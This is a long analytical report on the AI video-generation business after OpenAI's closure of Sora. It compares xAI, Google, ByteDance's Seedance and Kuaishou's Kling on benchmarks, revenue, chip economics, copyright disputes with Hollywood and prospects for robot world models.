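Within three weeks, about 60 of the people who worked on the tool had lost their jobs. That was most of the team, as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* revealed. A few employees remained to keep the product going. 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a short report of 13 November, adds that users could still make videos but that the tool's future was uncertain, and that the company was concentrating on coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. (Kitson's account can be read as placing the cuts in September, when the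 company ended a separate tutoring programme.)

OpenAI also favored coding and agents, which it chose over Sora. Kitson, drawing on reports in The New York Times, writes that Musk pressed technical staff to pay more attention to revenue per GPU than to benchmark scores. This is nearly the same test OpenAI said it had applied to Sora.

SpaceX could instead rent its chips to another AI company at a clear market price. Anthropic, whose coding tools had helped push OpenAI into its change of strategy, signed and revised a series of rental agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December, Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026). SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than its rocket and communications businesses combined, and rent was the main reason for the growth.

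This could explain why xAI kept its video team in March, before any of the agreements with Anthropic existed, and cut it in November. By the autumn, anyone at SpaceX who wanted chips for a new video model was competing with a customer who would pay billions for them. Musk briefly renamed an internal chat group to refer to selling computing power, because the company's own products were not competitive enough.

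That joke also suggests a simpler reason for the cuts, which is that Musk was unhappy with how xAI's products were doing. A company may drop a weak product regardless of what the chips it uses could earn elsewhere. It is as hard to tell how much each reason mattered here as it is for Sora.

Unlike OpenAI, SpaceX has been buying chips much faster than its own products need them, and it had too few profitable uses for them. Analysts at the bank Nomura think that Musk's companies will get 20% to 40% of next year's supply of one of Nvidia's main AI systems. Laying off the video team freed few chips, since Grok Imagine is still running. The saving comes mostly from salaries and from not training new models, much as OpenAI's biggest saving on video may have come from cancelling a training run.

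The rent may not last, because after early 2027 either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. An unconfirmed report in November suggested that Anthropic would not continue past the middle of the year, and Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the chips back. If it does and cannot find another customer, SpaceX could use the chips to make video without losing much rent, but by then it will have few people left who know how to improve the model.

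### Companies that sell only video

Specialist video companies are in a different position because they have no successful chatbot to move their chips to. Runway, an American company that makes video tools for film-makers and advertisers, raised $315 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $5.3 billion. In 2025 it was reportedly aiming for $300 million in annual revenue. As a private company, it does not have to publish accounts, so outsiders cannot check whether it reached that target or how much it spent on chips.

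In April 2025, the British company Synthesia passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount its current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody cancelled. Synthesia mostly sells training and marketing videos in which an artificial presenter reads a script. These videos are easier to make than Sora's invented scenes, and they can save a company a good deal of money if it would otherwise hire a presenter and a film crew.

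Both companies have found professionals who will pay for AI video, while OpenAI never got most of its app's users to pay. But video also has to earn less to be worthwhile for them. In the invented example, a specialist that rents a chip for $3 an hour and sells the video for $5 makes $2. OpenAI would turn down the same job because it could make $7 from coding. So even if Runway became very profitable, that wouldn't show that OpenAI was wrong to close Sora.

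Investors' enthusiasm is also poor evidence that video is profitable today. Runway said it would use its new money to train world models, so its investors may value that prospect more than its current sales.

### The figures that are missing

Google's decision to stay shows that a shortage of chips does not force every company out of video, but it doesn't prove that Google makes money there. Neither Google nor SpaceX publishes the revenue or costs of its video generator, and a large company can keep a loss-making product for years because the product helps another of its businesses or because the company doesn't want to leave the market to a rival.

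For Google, one would need to know what Omni and Veo earn from developers, how much chip time they use, and what the same chips earn from other Gemini customers. Advertising revenue is harder to attribute to video, because many businesses that used Google's video tools would have bought advertisements anyway. Google would have to compare them with similar businesses that did not use the tools.

SpaceX's figures would be simpler to interpret, because Grok Imagine's revenue per hour of chip time could be compared with the rent Anthropic pays for an hour on a similar chip. If video earned less, Musk had the same reason to cut it that OpenAI's leaders gave for closing Sora. Musk has been asking staff for revenue per GPU, so someone at SpaceX has probably already done the calculation.

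## Chinese video models after Sora

Unlike Google and SpaceX, the Chinese company Kuaishou has published revenue figures for its video generator, Kling. These figures are the best public evidence of whether AI video can earn money. Comparing Sora with Kling and its Chinese rivals also helps show whether competitors had already overtaken Sora when OpenAI gave it up. Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 on 4 February 2026, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, released Seedance 2.0 in China at about the same time. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora.

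### Seedance, Kling and Wan

Seedance 2.0 accepts a written prompt along with up to nine images, three video clips and three sound clips. A user can supply these to show the model a character's face, for example, or a camera movement to imitate. The model returns a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at 480p or 720p. It can also edit or continue an existing video.

ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) covers test results much more than method. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), the report on the previous version, explains more of the method. That model is a diffusion transformer, like Sora, but it has two branches, joined by a module, that generate picture and sound together. After the main training, ByteDance trained it further on selected high-quality material and then on human preferences. For the preference training, developers usually build separate software that predicts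 which clips people will like, then adjust the video model so that its clips score better. ByteDance also made the model more than ten times faster, which would have greatly reduced the chip time each clip needed.

Kling 3.0 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, at up to 4K resolution and 60 frames a second, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes Kling as a diffusion transformer.

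Alibaba's Wan 2.1, the model whose energy use Delavande and colleagues measured, differs from both because its open licence lets anyone download it, change it and build products on it. When ByteDance compared six models at turning a still image into a video, Wan 2.6 scored lowest for motion, with 2.32 out of 5, compared with 2.80 for Kling 3.0 and 3.35 for Seedance 2.0. But a free model limits what other companies can charge for one that is only slightly better.

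Seedance and Kling have both improved since. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. The model makes 30-second clips from up to 50 reference files, and users can change what happens at a particular moment without starting again. 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* describes its clips as longer and steadier than its predecessor's but still weak on details. Kling 4.0, which Kuaishou released to everyone on 15 October, also makes 30-second clips.

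### Where Sora stood

Researchers from UC Berkeley created Arena, a website where visitors see clips from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns thousands of these votes into a score for each model. On the usual version of this scale, a model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

ByteDance reproduces Arena's text-to-video ranking from 8 April 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement and while the Sora app was still open.

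| Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | 1450 ± 15 | 2,702 |
| Veo 3.1, 1080p | 1371 ± 16 | 5,878 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1369 ± 14 | 13,629 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1364 ± 8 | 27,737 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1363 ± 11 | 39,212 |

Seedance led Sora 2 Pro by 86 points, which means that people should prefer Seedance's clip about 62% of the time. Its score was still preliminary, but the lead was much larger than the margins of error. Sora and Google's Veo had nearly the same score, and Arena estimated that Sora's true rank could be anywhere from second to ninth. ByteDance had therefore overtaken both OpenAI and Google, but Google stayed in video.

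Kling is not in Arena's top five, but it led a separate ranking for videos without sound by the company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 1248, according to the automated survey. The two sites' scores are not comparable because each site has its own voters and set of models.

Sora 2 had strong Chinese competition from the start. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) shows the company's first Seedance model leading both Artificial Analysis video rankings on 10 June 2025, almost four months before Sora 2 came out. Since April, ByteDance and Google have released newer models, and OpenAI has stopped selling Sora 2. Sora 2 would probably rank lower today if it were still available.

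### What the votes leave out

A vote between two clips measures which one looks better to a non-paying visitor. It doesn't account for price or waiting time, or test whether a character will look the same in the next shot, which matters a great deal to film-makers. Voters may also reward a model for weak copyright filters, because a convincing Spider-Man is more fun to watch than a refusal or a vague substitute.

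ByteDance's own tests provide some of the missing information. The company asked experts from advertising and game production to help judge the models, and rated each clip from 1 to 5 on several qualities. These are the average scores for videos made from text.

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
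| Appearance | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Matching sound to picture | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

Kling's videos looked better than Sora's and had more natural motion, but Sora followed instructions slightly better, and instructions about sound much better. A customer might reasonably have picked either.

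ByteDance also counted a clip as usable on a given quality if it scored at least 3. For motion, 98% of Seedance's clips passed, compared with 65% of Sora's. Ten seconds of Sora 2 Pro cost at least $3 through the API, so at that rate each clip with usable motion would have cost at least $4.60 on average.

These results favour ByteDance, which ran the tests and chose the prompts. It also improved the look of its videos using a related study in which people tried to tell its clips from real footage. Four of the 17 sound categories are specific to Chinese, including dialects and opera, which OpenAI had less reason to work on. But Seedance also beat Sora at following instructions for English speech, by 4.25 to 3.64, and Arena's voters agreed with ByteDance about which model was best.

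### Physics and robots

Better video could also bring Chinese companies closer to world models. In ByteDance's tests, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.38 for motion in scenes of physical phenomena, ahead of Kling 3.0 at 3.08 and Sora 2 Pro at 2.77. ByteDance says implausible movement still occurs and lists modelling the physical world more accurately as future work.

Seedance scored well for physics, but that doesn't make it a world model. It turns a user's instructions into a finished clip, whereas a robot's software has to predict and compare the results of several possible actions, and those predictions must be correct as well as convincing. ByteDance's judges did not test Seedance for this. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) lists robotics among the fields in which customers use Kling, but those customers could be using it only to make example footage for training robots.

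### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

On 11 February 2026 the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and wrote that it took a two-line prompt. The software developer Aron Peterson wondered whether the prompt was the only input, because ByteDance's examples included a fight that stunt performers had filmed in front of a green screen. Other users rewrote the ending of *Stranger Things* and had Superman fight the Marvel villain Thanos on Mars. One claimed to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents, according to a letter in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, published by Senator Blackburn's office.

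Hollywood reacted faster and more forcefully to Seedance 2.0 than it had to Sora. Within days, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony had sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the association sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company. The association gave ByteDance a week to explain in writing what it was doing about the problem. Disney called ByteDance's use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to ArcaMax. Disney had by then agreed to license many of those characters to OpenAI.

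ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. A digest from Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company restricted realistic faces and protected characters, and that Japan began an investigation. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reports that ByteDance had planned to launch the model worldwide in mid-March, with an API for businesses and an app for the public, but put the launch on hold. This account comes from two people who spoke to The Information, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (*ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes*, 2026).

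After a short delay, ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora. The model was available to paying users in much of the world, including the United States and Japan (DeepLearning.AI, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*). In August, ByteDance brought Seedance 2.5 to TikTok (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok rolls out Dreamina Seedance 2.5*).

On 17 August ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed a memorandum of understanding on protecting films and shows. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) quotes the association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, as saying that months of "constructive engagement" had led to meaningful safeguards. The two sides have not published the safeguards. *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, reports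 a study in which ByteDance's new model, Seedance 2.5, blocked attempts to use Hollywood material.

The memorandum mainly covers what Seedance produces. It doesn't settle whether ByteDance trained the model on the studios' films, or pay the studios for any such training, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA*. The studios could still sue, but a case against a company based in China would be harder to win than one against OpenAI. ByteDance already faces one American lawsuit over YouTube videos it allegedly copied to train an earlier model, MagicVideo. In October a court let that case continue, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

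ByteDance faced a fiercer copyright dispute than OpenAI had and ended up with a better model and an understanding with the studios. Its distance from American courts may have helped. But the studios settled for filters, which OpenAI could also have offered, so copyright looks even less likely to have forced Sora's closure.

### What Kling earns

Kuaishou runs a short-video app with 417 million daily users and earns most of its money from advertising and live streaming. The table shows Kling's known revenue, with approximate conversions at the November 2026 exchange rate.

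| Period | Revenue in yuan | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | over 400 million | $60 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | over 300 million | $45 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over 850 million | $127 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 (brokers' forecast) | about 850 million | $127 million |

The 2025 figures are from *TikTok rival Kuaishou’s profit beats estimates on AI tool monetization*, and the 2026 figures are from DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. *China’s Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* (Lv, 2025) reports that Kuaishou first hoped its video generator, Kling, would earn $60 million in 2025 and by November expected $140 million. Kling earned about $20 million in December alone, judging by the annual rate of $240 million that Kuaishou announced. By spring 2026 it was earning about twice as much a month.

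That growth seems to have stopped over the summer, although the brokers made their forecast before Kuaishou announced its results. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) attributes third-quarter revenue growth of almost 90% to Wanqing, a Kuaishou service that helps other companies customise and run AI models. DoNews mistakenly attributes it to Kling.

Kling's main customers are businesses that use its API and professional creators who pay for subscriptions. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said that Kling's sales rose after the full release of Kling 4.0, as did the number of users and the amount each paying user spent (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). The release came two weeks after the third quarter ended, so the increase should appear in the next results. Customers use Kling for advertisements, games, film planning and short dramas, which are serials in very short episodes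 that people in China watch on their phones. Cheng also mentioned on Kuaishou's earnings call an animated feature film that is using Kling in 4K (ITBear, 2026, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿*).

People spent an estimated $2.1 million inside the Sora app over its entire life, not counting ChatGPT subscriptions and API sales. Kling's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was about 60 times that amount, which shows that people will pay for AI video when it helps them do their jobs.

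### Whether Kling makes a profit

Kuaishou as a whole lost 960 million yuan ($144 million) in the third quarter, after a profit of 4.5 billion yuan a year earlier. Its shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Much of the trouble was unrelated to Kling, as advertising revenue fell 11% and live-streaming revenue fell 19%.

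Kuaishou reports Kling's costs together with the rest of the company's, so the loss doesn't show whether Kling itself makes money, but the spending figures suggest that making a profit would be difficult. Kuaishou spent 1.5 billion yuan more on research and development than in the same quarter of 2025, and DoNews attributes nearly all of the increase to training large models and to computing. The increase is almost twice Kling's quarterly revenue, though some of it paid for AI in Kuaishou's other products.

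Kuaishou also planned capital spending of 26 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mostly on computing for Kling and its other large models. It has not published how much of that computing is for Kling. If all the money went on chips that last five years, they would cost 5.2 billion yuan a year, while Kling's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate is 3.4 billion. Kling would have 800 million yuan a year left for electricity, staff and everything else if it used half the chips, but at three-quarters the chips alone would cost more than its revenue.

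Investors put $3 billion into Kling in a deal that closed on 30 October, leaving Kuaishou with about 68% of the business. Kuaishou plans to rent more of its computing power instead of buying it, which should reduce the strain on its cash.

Kuaishou also benefits from AI video through advertising. Between January and September, the number of short dramas active on its app each day more than quadrupled, partly because AI made them cheaper to produce. Advertising by companies that sell dramas and similar content more than doubled in a year. As with Google, a video generator can therefore be worth more to Kuaishou than the generator's own sales.

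### Whether OpenAI left the field to China

In spring 2026, just as Sora was about to close, Americans who paid for CapCut could use a Chinese model that Arena's voters preferred to every American one. This is the best evidence that OpenAI ceded AI video to Chinese companies. The loss could last, since studios that organise their work around Seedance or Kling may be slow to switch again. In October ByteDance was offering a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to about 20 studios and directors, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

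But Chinese companies still had strong American competition after Sora closed. OpenAI hadn't been leading the field, since its model was behind Seedance and level with Google's. In Arena's separate ranking for animating still images, xAI's Grok Imagine was only 29 points behind Seedance, which means it should have won about 46% of the votes between them.

The market was also crowded well before then. In November 2025 Cheng told investors that many large internet companies and start-ups had entered it, which he took as a sign of its potential (Zhitong Finance's *Kuaishou (01024) Cheng Yixiao* (2025)). This competition has put Kling under pressure from a much richer rival, ByteDance. DoNews reports that nearly 95% of the short-drama industry uses ByteDance's Seedance, and that ByteDance plans to spend about 200 billion yuan a year on capital investment, almost eight times as much as Kuaishou.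 Google's 30% price cut in November probably added to the pressure.

Neither ByteDance nor Kuaishou has published the profit on its video model, so it is harder to establish whether margins in video are low. But revenue from Kuaishou's model, Kling, was only about 2% of OpenAI's in the second quarter. In the following quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by more than $3 billion, roughly 25 times Kling's second-quarter revenue. To compete for a business of Kling's size, OpenAI would have had to pay for the training run it cancelled, and then for another whenever ByteDance released a better model. Falling behind therefore made staying in video more expensive, even if it was not the reason OpenAI left.

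Kling's weekly audience grew by 4% just after the announcement, but its revenue appears to have been flat in the first full quarter after the Sora app closed. This may mean that OpenAI did not abandon many paying customers, since Kling should have gained some of them. However, some may have chosen Seedance or Google instead, and developers could use Sora's API until 24 September. Kuaishou's results for the last three months of 2026 will be the first to cover a full quarter without Sora.

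## What became of Sora's research, team and model

OpenAI stopped selling video, but said in March that Sora's researchers would keep working on world simulation for robots. It may therefore have kept the research behind the product, though how far that is true depends on whether making videos helps to train robots and on who stayed at OpenAI to do the work.

### Why a video model might help a robot

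OpenAI's researchers argued in their February 2024 technical report on the first Sora that building ever larger video models was a promising path to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. A falling ball shows why this might work. It drops about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second, 20 centimetres in two tenths and 44 in three. A model that predicted a steady speed of 5 centimetres per tenth would put the ball at 15 centimetres after three tenths, and training would adjust the model's numbers to reduce that error. Training on millions of clips can therefore lead the model to capture something like gravity without anyone programming it in.

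OpenAI supported the argument with examples more than measurements. The researchers wrote that Sora began to keep a scene consistent as the camera moved through it when they used more computing power in training. It could also show a painter leaving strokes that stayed on the canvas, or a man leaving bite marks in a burger. But they also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass breaking.

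Robot developers are interested in simulators because they have little data. The internet is full of text and video, but to record a robot folding a shirt, somebody has to own the robot and operate it. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led its earlier robotics work, said in 2021 that the lack of data was a reason for ending that work. A good simulator could let a robot practise millions of times without breaking anything.

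A video generator is not yet a suitable simulator for robots, because a robot's software must predict the result of each action it might take. To move a cup to a shelf, for example, the software could propose 100 small arm movements, predict the result of each, and carry out the one that brings the cup closest to the shelf. It would then observe the result and repeat the process. The model must learn to make these predictions from examples that pair each movement with its result, but most internet videos contain no record of the forces or commands involved.

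### What tests of physics have found

A model could also predict falling balls well by remembering similar clips, without learning a general rule. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two. They trained diffusion transformers, the kind of model behind Sora, on up to three million simple animations in which balls moved, collided or fell according to exact equations.

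The models' predictions were almost perfect when the researchers tested them on speeds and sizes within the range of the training clips. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large or more, and neither a bigger model nor more clips solved the problem. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model only on slow and fast balls, then gave it the start of a clip with a ball moving at medium speed. The model tended to continue the clip with a slow or fast ball.

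The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. The researchers used eight kinds of object and put four in each scene, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for the test. A model trained on six combinations produced visibly unphysical clips 67% of the time, but training on 60 reduced this to 10%. This supports OpenAI's bet on scale to some extent, since internet video contains an enormous variety of scenes. It also suggests that a robot could not rely on the model in a situation unlike anything in the training videos.

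*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested video models against real footage. The researchers filmed 66 physical events, including falling dominoes and poured liquids, twice from each of three angles, which produced 396 eight-second videos. They gave each model a written description and either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, and had it generate the next five seconds. They then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real clips, using a scale on which two real takes of the same event would score 100.

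The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given the first three seconds of video. The first version of Sora, working from a single frame, came last with 10. But Sora's clips looked the most real, and a multimodal language model asked to pick out the generated video from a pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, little better than guessing. The researchers found no relationship between realism and physical accuracy across the models they tested.

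This is a problem for OpenAI's argument because people judge video generators largely by how their clips look. A company could make its videos more popular for years without making them any more useful to a robot. However, Sora could score badly on the test for reasons other than poor physics. A single frame of a swinging pendulum does not show which way the pendulum is moving, so a model may have to guess. A clip would also have scored badly if the camera moved, even if its physics were perfect.

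Later models have done better. In April 2025 the Chinese start-up Sand AI reported that its Magi-1 model scored 56 with the opening seconds as input and 30 with only one frame. OpenAI presented a missed basketball shot in a Sora 2 video as a sign of better physics, but it chose that example itself. ByteDance's judges later rated Sora 2 Pro below Seedance and Kling for physical motion.

### From simulated to real robots

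An imperfect simulator can still be useful for training robots. In 2019 OpenAI used one to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The engineers kept changing the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the real world would be like one more variation. The trained hand could manipulate a real cube, but it completed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time.

That simulator calculated movement from explicit equations, so the engineers knew what they were varying. A video model might simulate things that are hard to program, such as cloth or spilled soup, but nobody would know in advance where it was wrong. If it consistently showed wet glasses as easy to grip, a robot that practised in it would learn a grip that fails on real ones.

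Meta has produced better evidence that video can help robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could then plan movements for arms in two laboratories where it had not trained, allowing them to pick up objects and move them. The small amount of robot data suggests that the model had learned a good deal from ordinary video.

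But Meta's model predicts a compact description of what will happen instead of generating video, and it leaves out details such as the grain of a table. The researchers compared it with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Cosmos needed about four minutes to plan each movement, against 16 seconds for Meta's model, and never succeeded in moving an object from one place to another. Meta had an interest in that result, and video generators have become faster since. Still, the comparison suggests that a company could pursue world models without building on a generator like Sora, whose main purpose was to make every pixel look right.

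### What OpenAI has done since

Robotics gave OpenAI a more hopeful way to describe the closure than cost or falling use. OpenAI had already been talking about simulation for two years, so it didn't invent this reason in March. Tech Brew's *openai shuts down sora app* describes the move to world simulation for robots as common among video AI companies.

OpenAI seems serious about robots. 智东西, summarising The Information, reports that the company had restarted its robotics project by October. OpenAI does not appear to have released a world model, a robot or any results from the former Sora team by early December, but eight months is a short time for such research, so the lack of releases is weak evidence of how well the work is going.

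OpenAI also hasn't said how many of Sora's researchers stayed or how many chips they have. World simulation can use as much computing as video generation, and in March OpenAI cancelled the team's next big training run. The researchers may therefore be working on a much smaller scale than before. OpenAI might also build its robots mainly on the GPT models, in which case the Sora line of research would have ended with the product.

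### The people who left

By late April 2026, both researchers who had led the creation of Sora had left OpenAI. Tim Brooks went to Google DeepMind in October 2024, two months before the first Sora was released to the public, to work on video generation and world simulators. His departure had nothing to do with the app's closure, but it meant that the team behind the app worked without one of its founders.

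Bill Peebles, who had helped invent the diffusion transformer before joining OpenAI, stayed for another year and a half and led Sora through its launch and closure. On 17 April, 24 days after the closure was announced and nine days before the app stopped working, he said he was leaving too, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

Two other senior people left on the same day. Kevin Weil had run OpenAI for Science, a project to build AI tools for researchers, and Srinivas Narayanan was the technology chief for business products. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* links the departures to the company's retreat from "side quests" and says that OpenAI was also dismantling the science project. But Narayanan worked in the business that OpenAI was trying to expand, so the retreat is unlikely to explain all three departures.

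Peebles's departure casts some doubt on the plan to keep the research going. In March he told colleagues that the goal was to automate the physical economy, and within four weeks he had stepped down from leading the team meant to pursue it. He may simply have wanted to start a company, but his next work was closer to the product OpenAI had closed than to the research it said it was keeping.

### The start-up with Katzenberg

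The Information reported in September that Peebles and the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg were starting a company that would train its own video models and try to win over film-makers (*Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*). The third founder is Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox who had earlier co-founded the investment firm WndrCo with Katzenberg. The new company was talking to possible investors, reportedly including Andreessen Horowitz.

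Katzenberg ran Disney's film studio in the 1980s and early 1990s, then co-founded DreamWorks. He later founded Quibi, an app for short, professionally made shows on phones. It announced its closure in October 2020 after about six months, almost exactly as long as Sora lasted.

On 23 September Katzenberg published an essay on X comparing AI in film to the arrival of sound, which put cinema musicians out of work but led to the film musical and the modern score. Lang (2026) points out in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* that Katzenberg had predicted in 2023 that AI could cut the time and cost of making animation by up to 90% within three years. Katzenberg repeated the forecast in the essay and urged artists to negotiate for consent, credit and pay. Lang found little in the essay about how cheaper production would lead to work for the artists who lose their jobs.

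Two days later, Waxman (2026) reported in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio* that Katzenberg was planning a studio to make films and television programmes with AI. This may be the same company as the one with Peebles, or a separate venture. The difference matters commercially because a studio earns money from its own films, while a company that sells tools needs other film-makers as customers, and they may not want to depend on a competitor.

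### The talks about Sora

On 12 October The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing a way to bring Sora back through the new start-up. Under the proposal, according to 智东西, the start-up would heavily adapt Sora, sell software or other services based on it, and give OpenAI shares.

The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Having them would let it run Sora on any suitable chips, train it further on film-makers' material and keep using it if OpenAI changed its plans again. Otherwise, it would probably have to send its work to machines that OpenAI controls, which would leave it as dependent on OpenAI's plans as Disney had been.

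AI companies guard the weights of their best models closely because anyone with a copy can use or study the model without the company's involvement. OpenAI had less to lose than usual because it had stopped selling Sora, and Peebles already knew how the model worked and how the team had trained it. But the weights could reveal details that Peebles does not remember, and they would be easier to steal from a small company than from OpenAI.

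The number of shares was also undisclosed. Shares in a new company may become worthless, so OpenAI would be taking much the same risk that Disney was ready to take when it agreed to accept warrants in return for the use of its characters. Paying in shares would leave the start-up more cash for chips and salaries.

Sora could also save the founders a lot of time, because they could start from a finished model. In September they were planning to train their own models, which would mean months of work before they had anything to show a director. By October, however, Sora 2 was a year old and ByteDance and Google had released newer models, so the start-up would still need to improve Sora or find film-makers who cared more about control than picture quality.

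Neither company had commented publicly when the report came out, and no agreement appears to have followed by early December. On 23 October, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* mentioned the start-up again but did not report a deal over Sora. It described "a quiet renaissance" in AI video. The headline refers to Utopai Studios, another AI film company, which had been valued at $1 billion or more.

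### What a revival would mean

If the start-up ran Sora on its own chips, the deal would fit OpenAI's account of the closure well, because OpenAI would own part of a video business without taking chips away from coding and agents.

The arrangement would fit less well with a shortage of chips if OpenAI kept the model's weights and supplied the computing. It would then have to choose again between film-makers and coding customers, unless the start-up paid enough to make up the difference or OpenAI now had chips to spare. OpenAI's other plans suggest that it was becoming less strict about side projects. It was restarting robotics and still developing an expensive personal device. It had also hired a co-founder of Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers, to run a new division for "creator products". If OpenAI could find resources for all of these but not for Sora, it must have thought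 that video had worse prospects, and a general shortage would be only part of the explanation.

If the start-up succeeded with a professional Sora, that would support the view that the model was useful and the social network was the mistake. It would not show that the social app could have lasted, because a director who needs a particular shot has a reason to return to the software and a budget to pay for it, which most of the app's users lacked. Kling already earns most of its money from businesses and professional creators. *Lights out for Sora*, which Enders Analysis published after the closure, predicted that AI video would settle around "more targeted, industry-ready tech", which is close to what the start-up plans.

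The talks are harder to interpret as evidence for or against the copyright explanation. OpenAI was willing to consider offering Sora to Hollywood again, so it probably did not regard the model as too dangerous to use. Film-makers working with their own characters would also cause fewer disputes than fans asking for SpongeBob. But the studios could still ask which films OpenAI had used to train the model. OpenAI might also hope that taking shares, instead of running the service itself, would give it some distance from whatever Sora's new owners did with it. The contract would show how much that concern mattered, particularly if it says who pays when a studio sues.
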